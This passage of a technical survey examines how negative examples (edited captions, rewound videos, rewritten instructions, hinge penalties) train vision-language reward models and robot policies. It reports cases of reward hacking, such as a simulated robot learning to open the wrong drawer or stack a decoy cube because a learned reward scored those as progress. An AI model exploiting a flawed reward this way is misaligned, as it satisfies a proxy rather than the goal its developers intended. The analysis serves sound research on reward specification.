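Some newer methods make edited captions harder to recognise from the text alone. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two images and swaps words between their captions, then trains on four correct captions for each wrong one. The correct captions therefore vary in form too, although a program still generates every wrong one. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) pairs each image with an edited version and gives each its own text, so each text is correct for one image and wrong for the other. Editing captions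 alone cannot provide this balance. For robots, this would mean recording both tasks or editing the video.

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) studies a different error, in which a correct description gains one wrong detail. If an image shows elephants near a log, the similarity score should fall when "elephants" becomes "elephants away from the log". CLIP scored the shorter, correct description higher in only 34.0% of cases, and in 27.8% when the added detail was a relation. NegCLIP reached 45.5% on relations, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A robot's reward model would make the equivalent error if it scored "put the cup on the plate" higher than "pick up the cup" when the robot had only picked up the cup.

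Kargi and colleagues blame training on whole captions, which does not require the model to get each part right. Their model, CS-CLIP, keeps NegCLIP's loss and adds a second that contrasts single phrases with edited versions, such as "horse near barn" with "horse inside barn". Accuracy on added relations rose to 79.2%. When a different language model wrote the wrong details, CS-CLIP's accuracy was 63.4%. NegCLIP's also fell, to 33.2%, so most of CS-CLIP's drop probably reflects harder examples.

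An edited phrase such as "white horse", made from "brown horse", is wrong for its own image but can be correct for another, so it is probably harder to identify as wrong from its wording alone than a whole edited caption is. Kargi and colleagues also rule out the possibility that CS-CLIP simply prefers short descriptions. In 58.2% of cases, it ranked a correct longer description above the short one and the wrong longer description below it, compared with about 17% by chance. Its advantage over CLIP on other kinds of error is much smaller. Across 16 established benchmarks, it chose the right caption 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% for CLIP.

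## Video-Language Critic and ReWiND, rewards for matching video

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. The policy attempts a task, a reward model scores the video of the attempt against the instruction, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. LOReL used its scores only to choose between planned movements, but here the scores change the policy itself, so if the reward model gives high scores to the wrong task, the policy learns to do it.

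Many algorithms also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point π₀. If r(τ) is the total reward for an attempt τ and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ) / β).

Suppose a robot told to open the middle drawer does so in 20% of attempts, opens the upper drawer in 15% and achieves nothing in the rest. If opening either drawer earns 0.8, achieving nothing earns 0.1 and β is 1, the robot ends up opening the middle drawer in 30% of attempts and the upper one in 22%. Anyone watching only the success rate would miss that the robot also opens the wrong drawer more often.

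Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found this pattern when they trained a simulated robot with the reward model from *Robometer* (2026). Success at opening the middle drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer, rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own check of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Before this training, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

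### Video-Language Critic's loss

*Video-Language Critic* scores a whole video instead of one or two images. It takes 12 frames, encodes each with CLIP's image encoder, and passes the encodings and the encoded caption to a transformer. The transformer outputs a score S(v₁:ₜ, c) for how well the video v up to frame t fits the caption c.

The contrastive part of the loss is InfoNCE in both directions, between the videos and captions of a batch. For N videos, the ranking part adds

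(α/N) Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, S(vⁱ₁:ₜ, cⁱ) − S(vⁱ₁:ₜ₊₁, cⁱ)),

which penalises every drop in the score as a successful video goes on. If the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 4, for example, the only drop is from 3 to 2. The ranking part doesn't require the model to use the caption, since a score that never changes has no drops, and neither does one that rises in every video. Only the contrastive part links the score to the words.

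The paper points out that a model can do part of the contrastive task by finding the named objects in the scene. The researchers therefore add videos of failed attempts in similar scenes. These have no captions, so they serve only as extra wrong videos that the model has to reject for a given caption. A failed attempt to open a drawer still shows the drawer, so the model can't reject the video for "open the drawer" just by recognising the objects. For a caption about a window, the same video is just another random negative.

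### Choosing the right object in one scene

The researchers first developed the model on simulated picking tasks, with instructions such as "grasp the cyan object" or instructions that specify the larger or the front object. A model can score well on ordinary accuracy measures by recognising objects, so they built 19 test cases, each with videos that start from the same scene but show the arm reaching for different objects. The model passes a case if it scores the correct video above all the wrong ones. This resembles a swap test, except that the behaviour changes and the instruction stays fixed.

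The final version passed 88.4% of the cases, compared with 80.0% without the ranking loss. The difference is fewer than two cases on average, and the researchers used the same 19 cases to choose the weight α, so the final figure is probably optimistic. Letting the transformer read the caption and frames together made a larger difference. Also without the ranking loss, a version that compressed the video into a separate vector and compared it with the caption's vector passed 60.0%.

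The evidence that the failed videos help is mixed. Using them only as extra negatives raised accuracy from 76.8% to 80.0% in the version that processes the caption and frames together, but lowered it from 72.6% to 60.0% in the version that uses separate vectors for the caption and the video. The paper reports no version trained without failures, so their total contribution is unknown.

### Results on Meta-World

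Meta-World is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or pressing a button. The researchers trained the reward model on 2,000 successful videos and 1,600 failures. They made the failures by replacing many of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. They then trained a separate policy for each of 25 tasks and compared success rates after as much training as a policy needs to solve the task with a hand-written reward.

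| Average success rate | Completion signal only | With reward trained on Meta-World | With reward trained on Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easy tasks | 53% | 65% | 54% |
| 13 hard tasks | 62% | 91% | 72% |
| All 25 tasks | 58% | 78% | 63% |

Open X-Embodiment contains recordings from many robots and laboratories. The researchers used 698,000 of its episodes, of which only 0.33% show the robot that Meta-World simulates. This reward raised the average by five points, about as much as the uncertainty in the figures. On tasks that the policy solved both with and without the reward, it learned about twice as fast with it.

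Another experiment trained the reward on 40 tasks and tested it on six others. Policies trained with this reward averaged 72%, compared with 59% using a retrained LOReL and 41% using only the completion signal. The lead over LOReL is uncertain because there were only six test tasks.

All of these policies were trained with both the video reward and a completion signal from the simulator. The completion signal had 50 times the weight, so it could correct a video reward that favoured the wrong task. The results are therefore good evidence that the video reward speeds up learning, but weak evidence that it would specify the right goal by itself.

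A smaller planning test removed the completion signal. The model had to pick the successful video from six that started in the same scene. On tasks absent from its training, it picked correctly 80% of the time, compared with 36% for LOReL. But the five wrong videos showed the arm moving towards random positions, so a model could score well by ignoring the instruction and picking the video that seemed to accomplish something.

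### Failure prompts in Adapt2Reward

Video-Language Critic treats all failures alike, but *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts each task's failed videos into three clusters by their visual features. When the task is closing a drawer, the robots in one cluster never touch the drawer, those in another close it and then reopen it, and those in the third line up with it but don't finish closing it.

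Each cluster gets a *failure prompt*, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the task's text. The contrastive loss pulls a successful video towards the plain instruction and away from the versions with failure prompts. It pulls a failed video towards the instruction with its own cluster's failure prompt. A failed video therefore has a correct text to match, whereas under binary cross-entropy it only has to score low.

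Yang and colleagues tested the reward by using it to plan four tasks that were absent from the robot training videos. With human videos of six other tasks added to the training data, it succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 39% for LIV. That comparison also reflects a difference in data, since LIV received no videos of failures. They also trained their own model with binary cross-entropy on the failures, and it generalised less well than the version with failure prompts. The prompts capture in more detail how a task can go wrong. Performing a different task would be a separate kind of failure only if the dataset contained videos of it.

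### ReWiND's targets

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, replace contrastive scores with fixed targets. Their reward model R predicts how much of the task is complete. For a matching video of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T, so it rises steadily to 1. For an unrelated video, every target is 0. If o is the matching video, o′ the unrelated one and l the instruction, the loss is

Σₜ (R(o₁:ₜ, l) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁:ₜ, l)².

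Demonstrations contain few failures, so ReWiND makes its own by playing part of a video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, rewinding from the moment of the grasp makes it look as if the robot dropped the cup. The targets fall again as the video runs backwards. LOReL's reversed episodes swapped the first and last images, whereas ReWiND keeps the start of the attempt and reverses only what follows. (RoboReward, a later model, clips successful videos short to create partial progress.)

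The following example uses invented scores for a four-frame clip of a robot picking up a cup, with the instruction "pick up the cup".

| Video | Frames in order | Targets | Invented scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup clip | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.025 |
| A clip of a microwave | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.150 |
| The cup clip, rewound after frame 3 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.528 |

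The loss for the rewound clip is large because the scores keep rising while the robot undoes its work, as they would if the model only counted frames.

As a further precaution against counting frames, Zhang and colleagues gave their transformer a position marker only for the first frame. When they marked every frame, the scores followed time more closely in successful videos of new tasks, but the model became worse at ranking a policy's failed, nearly successful and successful attempts.

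ReWiND keeps its image and sentence encoders frozen because it has only about five robot demonstrations per task. To add variety, it includes about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment and uses a language model to paraphrase the instructions for its own demonstrations.

### Tests on matched and mismatched pairs

Zhang and colleagues scored videos of 17 new Meta-World tasks against all 17 instructions and displayed the scores as a grid, with the correct pairs on the diagonal. ReWiND's grid had the clearest contrast between correct and incorrect pairs, and ReWiND also did best in a smaller test with real robot videos.

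Most of the 17 tasks involve different objects, so recognising the object, such as a window or a faucet, explains part of this contrast. But the list also includes closing a door and locking it, and sliding a plate to the side and sliding it back. Scoring those pairs separately would be a stricter test, because the object is the same and only the required movement differs.

The other tests concern progress. In successful videos of new tasks, ReWiND's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with time, compared with 0.62 for Video-Language Critic. *TOPReward* (2026) points out that a score can correlate with progress and still be identical for every instruction.

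That paper also reports a grid test on 20 tasks, measuring how much of the normalised score falls on the correct pairs. Guessing would give 0.05. Robometer reached 0.149, while TOPReward, which takes its reward from the token probabilities of an ordinary vision-language model, reached 0.420. So specialised reward training does not guarantee that the reward will depend strongly on the instruction. *RynnValue* (2026) reports a clearer grid for its own model than for the earlier reward models it tested, but it uses a different measure, so its figures can't be compared with these.

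Training on rewound videos helped ReWiND judge failures. Zhang and colleagues ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by ReWiND's scores, and the correlation with the true order was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.56 without rewound videos and to 0.62 without paraphrased instructions. They did not train a version without the zero targets for unrelated videos, so the contribution of these mismatched negatives is unknown.

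### Training policies with ReWiND

The policies in these experiments do receive an instruction. Zhang and colleagues first trained a policy on 20 Meta-World tasks, then let it practise eight new tasks with ReWiND's reward. They chose tasks on which the policy already behaved reasonably. After 100,000 steps, its success rate was 79%, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic's reward. However, they trained Video-Language Critic only on their small set of demonstrations, while they trained ReWiND's reward model on both those demonstrations and the Open X-Embodiment recordings.

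On a pair of low-cost robot arms, an hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic's reward, it rose only from 8% to 10%. The tasks included opening a red bin surrounded by clutter and putting an orange cup on a red plate. Both instructions appear in ReWiND's list of training tasks, so these two tests changed the scene but not the wording. Another instruction, to put the "fruit-colored object" in the box, used new wording.

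Like Video-Language Critic, ReWiND relied on a success signal from outside its learned reward. In simulation, completing a task earned a bonus of 200, more than the learned reward could total over a 128-step episode, since it is at most about 1 per step. On the real robot, a person signaled success. The experiments therefore don't show what a policy would learn if ReWiND's learned reward were the only indication of success.

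Zhang and colleagues also report that ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. They attribute this partly to a penalty that kept the real robot close to its original behaviour, and partly to the time it takes to unlearn the wrong behaviour. This matters for policies with a vision shortcut, because if such a policy never tries the requested task, there are no good attempts for the reward to reinforce.

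### What the negatives leave out

A model can often reject an unrelated video by its setting or objects alone, but it has to judge progress to reject a failed or rewound attempt at the right task. Such an attempt usually involves the requested object, however, so the model can still ignore which object the instruction names. For example, a rewound video of a robot lifting a red cup never shows the robot lifting the blue cup beside it.

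ReWiND's real-robot data contains some of the missing pairs. Two of its training tasks are "move the orange cup from the left to the right" and "move the orange cup from the right to the left", which use the same words in a different order. Pairing either instruction with the other's video would give a hard negative that a model could not reject just by recognising objects and keywords.

Such pairs are rare in training, though. Only 20% of examples have a mismatched video, and 80% of each batch comes from Open X-Embodiment. If the mismatched videos come from the same mix and there are 20 equally common robot tasks, about 1% of the mismatched videos for "left to right" show the opposite move. Leaving rewinding aside, a model that could not tell the two sentences apart would minimise its squared error by predicting the average target, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01), or 99.75%, of t/T. It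 would give almost the full reward for moving the cup the wrong way, and this mistake would add only about 0.001 to the average squared error per frame.

Colour can cause the same problem. Luo and colleagues asked a simulated robot to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. In one arrangement, training with Robometer's reward raised the rate of stacking the decoy from 20% to 69%. Before training, they had predicted this from the scores of the starting policy's attempts. In the other two arrangements, decoy stacks did not increase.

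Their remedy changes the video instead of the reward model. They re-render each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't name shown in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. On the drawer task, success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The method needs no new labels, but it needs a simulator that can re-render the scene and a way to determine which objects the instruction names.

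## RoboReward, near-miss instructions written by language models

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write new instructions for an existing video, whereas ReWiND pairs an instruction with a video of an unrelated task. The robot in the video fulfilled some of these new instructions only in part. Every pair in RoboReward gets a score from 1 to 5, so the reward model has to judge how far the behaviour falls short of the instruction.

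RoboReward, from January 2026, addresses a shortage of failures in robot training data. The recordings in Open X-Embodiment are demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues give them all the top score, and a reward model trained only on them would have no examples of lower scores. To create failures, they replace the instruction for a successful recording with one the robot did not carry out. This method, which they call "inverse-HER", reverses hindsight experience replay (HER), a technique that turns a failed attempt into a success by replacing the goal with whatever the robot achieved.

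### Four new instructions for one video

The pipeline gives GPT-5 mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, one frame per second of a successful video and the original instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state, then uses that description to plan four other tasks that the video would fulfil to different degrees. Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, writes one command for each planned score, from lowest to highest. GPT-5 mini then checks the commands and scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, it rejects them and the pipeline tries again.

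The scores describe only the final state. A 1 means that nothing relevant to the command has changed, and a 2 means that the change is small and insufficient. A 3 means good progress, but with a major requirement or several smaller ones unmet. A 4 means that only one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means complete success.

In Lee and colleagues' example, a robot places a pepper in a pot on the stove. The pipeline may then write the instruction "place pepper in the shelf", which counts as partial progress because the robot moved the pepper. It may also write "clean the pot on the stove", which counts as no success.

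LOReL and ReWiND would have treated both commands as simply wrong. RoboReward can give a middling score for a wrong destination, so a policy trained with it gets some reward for putting the pepper in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues chose graded scores after experiments on three simulated tasks, in which policies learned faster from a model's progress scores than from its yes-or-no scores. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can label them more consistently.

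To avoid false negatives, the pipeline also forbids new commands that follow from the original one or are easier versions of it.

A second kind of negative keeps the instruction and changes the video. Lee and colleagues cut successful recordings short at early, middle and late points, and GPT-5 mini checks the clips' lower scores in the same way. The clips show the right objects, but the robot has not finished the task.

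### What the new instructions vary

The prompts in the paper's appendix give some idea of what the near misses can teach. For a score of 1, the planning model may choose a task with a completely different object, but for 3 and 4 it must keep the original target object and use the same name for it. Near misses scored 3 or 4 therefore vary where the object ends up or how it is placed, and rarely which object the robot should take. If the robot moved a red cup, "move the blue cup" would be a hard negative for colour, but the rules exclude it from these two scores.

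The final check may remove some of the most useful examples. Its prompt lists handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, but GPT-5 mini must also reject any command whose target object does not match the one in the video. Taken literally, this rule would discard "put the carrot in the pot" for the pepper video, even though 1 is the correct score. Another rule excludes commands whose end location clearly differs in colour or relative placement from the video's. Lee and colleagues probably meant these rules to catch misnamed objects. Some commands with a wrong destination do survive in the published examples, but the paper does not report how many pass the check.

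No step requires a command that has the same words in a different order. To score the two pepper commands correctly, a model has to detect that the robot moved the pepper and where the pepper ended up, so recognising the scene is not enough. The model can still score them without using grammar, because the commands contain different words.

### The benchmark and its scores

The dataset has 45,072 pairs for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. It combines 28 sources from Open X-Embodiment with RoboArena, a collection in which people gave robot policies their own instructions and rated each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues convert these ratings to the five-point scale. RoboArena, whose failures occurred naturally, supplies 7,337 of the training pairs and 1,000 of the test episodes. No original task description used in training appears in the test set.

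One human annotator per test episode checked the score against the video and discarded the episode if the two did not match. The remaining episodes make up the benchmark, RoboRewardBench. While deciding, the annotators saw the reasons GPT-5 mini generated for accepting the score, so their judgement was not fully independent of the pipeline.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to predict the score from a video and an instruction. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

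| Mean absolute error, January 2026 | All subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The overall error is an average that weights 23 subsets equally, so RoboArena accounts for only about 4% of it despite making up 35% of the test episodes. Fine-tuning the 8B model lowered its overall error by 0.227 and its RoboArena error by 0.079.

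GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for some caution, because the same model planned the new commands and filtered the labels. The benchmark therefore contains the cases where its answer had already matched the label. GPT-5 mini scores well above the untuned 8B model across all subsets combined, but slightly below it on RoboArena, where people supplied the scores.

Two newer models have lower errors than RoboReward 8B. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) reports an error of 0.400 for Flora-Rewarder, a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned at NVIDIA, and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship, which had no special training for the task. Kimi K3 had an error of 0.682 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.780. Leng and colleagues took RoboReward's 0.665 from the original paper and do not say whether their own average also weights the subsets equally. The weighting hardly affects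 the ranking, since RoboReward 8B's error would be about 0.70 if every episode counted equally.

Training method matters as well as data. A version of *Robometer* trained only on RoboReward's data reached 0.75, compared with 0.845 for RoboReward 4B.

### Which negatives lowered the error

Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model with parts of the data removed. The first row of the table shows the same model before any reward training.

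| Training data for the 4B model | All subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus rewritten instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus rewritten instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without added negatives made the model much worse overall than it was before training. In that data, every recording from Open X-Embodiment has a score of 5, and only RoboArena contains failures. A reward model can therefore use the vision shortcut too. It can fit most of the data by recognising which collection a video comes from, and would then give a 5 to almost anything that does not look like RoboArena.

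Rewritten instructions lowered the error from 1.450 to 1.075, still no better than the untuned model. The error fell below the untuned model's only when Lee and colleagues also added clipped videos. They conclude that the two kinds of negative complement each other. However, they did not test clipped videos without rewritten instructions, so the rewritten instructions might contribute less than the first drop suggests.

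The weak result may come from a clue in the text, as with edited captions. Without clipped videos, every original instruction from Open X-Embodiment has a score of 5 and every machine-written one has a lower score, so a model could learn to recognise which instructions Qwen3 invented. Qwen3 also corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, which removes part of the clue, but the new instructions may still differ in length or level of detail. Clipped videos weaken the link because they pair original instructions with low scores. Lee and colleagues don't report testing a model that sees only the text, which would show how well the wording alone predicts the score.

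On RoboArena, the three mixtures score 0.797, 0.813 and 0.806. The synthetic negatives therefore did not measurably help on the only natural failures in the benchmark. The large gains were all on the Open X-Embodiment subsets, where the pipeline that generated the training negatives also generated every test item with a score below 5.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to coverage. RoboArena uses a single robot platform, and all three mixtures include thousands of its episodes, so the model has already seen natural failures like those in the test. The other subsets contain many robots and scenes for which the only training failures are synthetic. This explanation is plausible, but the model may instead have learned what this pipeline's negatives look like, which would fit the results equally well. Training without RoboArena and then testing on it would help distinguish the two explanations.

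### Natural failures on other robots

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling five kinds of real robot, where the failures also occurred naturally. Complete successes were about twice as common among the tenth of attempts that RoboReward scored highest as in a random selection. So RoboReward's final scores also work on natural failures outside RoboArena, at least well enough for filtering recordings. The synthetic negatives may not be the reason, since the comparison includes no version trained without them.

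The same model, RoboReward 4B, was poor at detecting setbacks during an attempt, such as a dropped object. It lowered its score in only 4% of these cases, and its combined measure of precision and recall for detecting them was the worst among the specialised models. Liang and colleagues point out that five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Lee and colleagues trained the model only to grade how an episode ends, so this result is more a limit on the reward's uses than a failure at its intended task.

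Liang and colleagues also argue that rewritten instructions teach a model to recognise the task as a whole, whereas putting an object in the wrong place keeps the instruction and changes one relation in the scene. That distinction seems too sharp, because a video of a pepper going into a pot, paired with "place pepper in the shelf", is what one would record if a robot misunderstood the shelf command. The synthetic data lacks a video in the same scene where the pepper does go onto the shelf and the same command gets a score of 5.

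Further training also affected the subsets differently. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports that training both RoboReward models further on data about the stages of a task lowered their error on the Open X-Embodiment subsets. On RoboArena, the 4B model's error fell from 1.089 to 1.046, but the 8B model's rose from 0.996 to 1.018. Both starting errors are well above those Lee and colleagues published, so the test conditions probably differed.

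### Training a real robot

Lee and colleagues also used the 8B model as the reward for reinforcement learning on a WidowX, a small robot arm. They started with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions, and the training algorithm improved its behaviour by choosing the noise. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt.

| Success in 20 trials | Put the brown monkey on the yellow towel | Pull the drawer out |
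|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the reward | 10% | 45% |
| With RoboReward 8B as the reward | 50% | 80% |
| With a person judging success | 75% | 90% |

The gains over the starting policy are far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gaps between RoboReward and human rewards, which are five trials and two trials. These runs used no separate success signal, unlike the experiments with Video-Language Critic and ReWiND, so they are better evidence that a learned reward can train a policy by itself.

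We can learn little about language from them, however. The policy received a picture of the goal instead of an instruction. Only the reward model received the instruction, and it had to judge whether the only monkey or the only drawer in the scene had ended up in the right state. A reward model that ignored "brown" and "yellow" could have given the same rewards. The robot had no second drawer to open by mistake, unlike in the experiments of Luo and colleagues, and the reward model never received the wrong instruction in any run.

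The failures in the paper's appendix are all errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robots. It gave a score of 5 when the gripper had slipped to one side and the drawer was still closed, and a 2 when the robot had opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding a monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suspect that it infers the usual course of such an action from partial evidence. In all three cases, the model misjudged whether the action had succeeded. It did not confuse two objects or relations in any of them.

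*RoboReward* says only that similar false rewards help explain its own model's gap to human judgement. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) shows one case where the correct score is 1, but RoboReward 4B gives a 4 and RoboReward 8B gives a 5. In another, both give a 3 to a description that deserves a 5. *TrustRoboReward* attributes such errors to coarse cues from objects and actions, but these are hand-picked examples in which its own model does better.

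### Errors by dataset only

Lee and colleagues report errors separately for each dataset. RoboReward 8B's error is 0.100 on one collection of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. On a collection of household tasks such as setting a table, its error is 1.200, compared with 0.317 for GPT-5 mini. Lee and colleagues do not report errors by whether the instruction names a wrong object, attribute or relation, although their pipeline specifies a distinct way of failing for each low score and could have supplied those labels.

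The average error cannot replace that breakdown. Suppose 2% of the test items depended on attaching a colour or relation to the right object, and a model missed each of them by two points. Those misses would add only 0.04 to its overall error. A model with an overall error of 0.665 could therefore fail every item of this kind and have an error slightly below 0.665 on the rest.

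## Penalties in the policy's own action loss

A reward model affects a robot only through a planner or through reinforcement learning. A more direct approach is to use the wrong instruction in the policy's own imitation loss. The policy rates the recorded action a twice, once with the correct instruction l and once with a wrong one l′, and training adds a penalty unless the action is clearly more likely with l:

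max(0, m + log p(a | v, l′) − log p(a | v, l)).

The *margin* m sets how large the difference has to be. With m = 1, the penalty disappears once the recorded action is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with the correct instruction as with the wrong one. A penalty that falls in a straight line to zero and stays there is called a *hinge*.

| Probability with the correct instruction | Probability with the wrong instruction | Penalty for m = 1 |
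|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.69 |

The first row is a policy that ignores its instructions. If each scene has only one task, its ordinary imitation loss is nearly the same as that of a policy that uses them, but its hinge penalty is the full margin on every frame. The information ceiling from the first section does not apply to this penalty, because it pairs views with instructions that never accompany them in the data.

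As with the earlier losses, the penalty depends on binding only if the policy cannot rule out l′ by its nouns alone.

### Why the penalty needs a limit

Suppose training added log p(a | v, l′) to the loss without the margin and the maximum. Lowering the recorded action's probability under the wrong instruction from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce the loss by 4.6, and lowering it another hundredfold would reduce the loss by 4.6 again. Halving the action's probability under the correct instruction would add only 0.69. Both instructions pass through the same network, so training could keep lowering the total loss while the policy got worse at its tasks. With the hinge, once the gap reaches m, further lowering the probability under the wrong instruction no longer reduces the loss.

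Even with a limit, the penalty only discourages one action. If the robot put a cup on a plate and l′ is "put the cup in the bowl", the policy learns to make moving to the plate unlikely when given l′. Knocking the cup over would avoid the penalty just as well as putting it in the bowl. The policy has to learn the right movement for l′ from other recordings.

### Tasks that start the same way

Both cup tasks begin with the same reach towards the cup. During the reach, the recorded action is correct for both l and l′, so the pair is a false negative, even though the full recordings show different tasks.

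How much harm this does depends on how often each task occurs. Consider an example with two tasks, where every recording of one task uses the other's instruction as l′, m = 1, and the penalty has the same weight as the imitation loss. If the tasks are equally common, the two penalties cancel, and the best policy reaches for the cup every time. But if the plate task has three times as many recordings, the best policy makes the correct reach with probability 1 for the plate and only e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 for the bowl. The imitation loss for the bowl recordings is too small to outweigh the penalty from the plate recordings.

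The problem is worse for an edited instruction with no recorded demonstrations, because no imitation loss opposes the penalty. The policy would learn to make the correct reach at most 37% of the time. Applying the penalty only to frames where the two tasks call for different actions could avoid this, but identifying those frames requires recordings of both tasks or some other method.

A policy can also satisfy the hinge without looking at the scene. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions on the data, a policy can fit its demonstrations by using the instruction to look up a stored movement. Such a policy responds strongly to a changed instruction, so it would have a low penalty, but it fails when the objects swap places and the instruction stays the same. The paper addresses this by adding examples that change the scene instead of the instruction,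 so that the same instruction calls for different actions.

### Comparing prediction errors

Many current VLA models have no probability p(a | v, l) that is easy to compute. π0.5 and others use *flow matching*, which turns random noise into an action in several small steps. In training, the network receives a mixture aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t a₁ of noise a₀ and the recorded action a₁, and predicts the direction from one to the other. Its error is

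E(l) = ‖u(aₜ, t, v, l) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²,

where u is the network's prediction. To get the exact likelihood of an action, one has to follow the whole path from noise to action and track how the flow stretches or compresses the space around it, which is expensive to repeat for every training example.

Researchers therefore often use the error as a stand-in for −log p. *RedFlow* (2026) does this in a baseline that trains a policy to prefer good actions to bad ones. For instructions, the hinge would become

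max(0, m + E(l) − E(l′)).

Both errors should use the same noise and the same t, since otherwise their difference would partly reflect which draw was easier. The margin also needs a new scale. In the pilot runs from the first section, the training loss was 0.08 with language and 0.13 without it. A margin of 1 would therefore require the error under a wrong instruction to be more than ten times the normal error, which the policy could achieve only by predicting absurd movements.

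It is unclear whether anyone has trained a VLA model with this penalty on instructions. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TTT in VLA Models*, tested it on demonstrations. A person covers one of three cups in a short video, and the robot then has to pick that cup. The model stores the video in a memory made of small networks whose weights change as it watches. For a robot recording i, the researchers compared the flow-matching error Lᵢᵢ, using the memory of its own video, with the error Lᵢⱼ, using the memory of another video. Everything else stayed the same, including the language instruction. The penalty was the average of

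max(0, Lᵢᵢ − Lᵢⱼ).

After 10,000 training steps, the robot picked the right cup in 12.5% of trials with the penalty and 25% without it. Choosing at random would give 33%. The difference is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the success rate without the penalty fell from 25% to 13% by step 60,000. There is clearer evidence that neither model used the video, since removing it changed the error on held-out recordings by less than 0.15% in both versions.

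The missing margin may be part of the reason. A model that ignores the video has Lᵢᵢ = Lᵢⱼ, so its penalty is zero and gives it no signal to change. If the three cups were equally common targets, about a third of the swapped videos would have pointed to the same cup, making them false negatives. Training used only 264 pairs of videos and robot recordings. The added terms, including one that pushed the memories of different videos apart, made training five times slower. Zhou and colleagues also let the penalty adjust only how the model wrote its memory, not how it predicted actions from that memory. A text instruction needs no such memory, so the result is weak evidence about how well a hinge on instructions would work.

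### LangForce, a contrast with no instruction at all

LangForce trains one branch of the policy with the instruction and another without it, so it doesn't need to choose a wrong instruction. It aims to reward what the instruction adds.

Lian and colleagues insert 64 trainable tokens, called *latent action queries*, into the input of a vision-language model. The network that generates actions receives only the model's output at these tokens. The vision-language model reads from left to right, so the position of the queries determines what they can contain:

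- In the image-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries cannot see the instruction.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries can see both.

Both branches share their weights and learn to predict the recorded action by flow matching. In the image-only branch, this action loss trains only the action network, so that it does not teach the vision-language model to rely on the scene. The total loss is

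0.7 E_full + 0.3 E_image − 0.1 R,

where R is the likelihood-ratio term. If h stands for the queries' output in the image-only branch,

R = log p(l | v, h) − log p(l | v).

During training, the second part of R is treated as a constant, because otherwise the model could increase R just by getting worse at predicting instructions. After training, the robot uses only the full branch, so the method does not slow it down.

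### A ratio that never sees the action

The appendix to the LangForce paper derives R from the quantity

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)] = log p(l | v, a) − log p(l | v),

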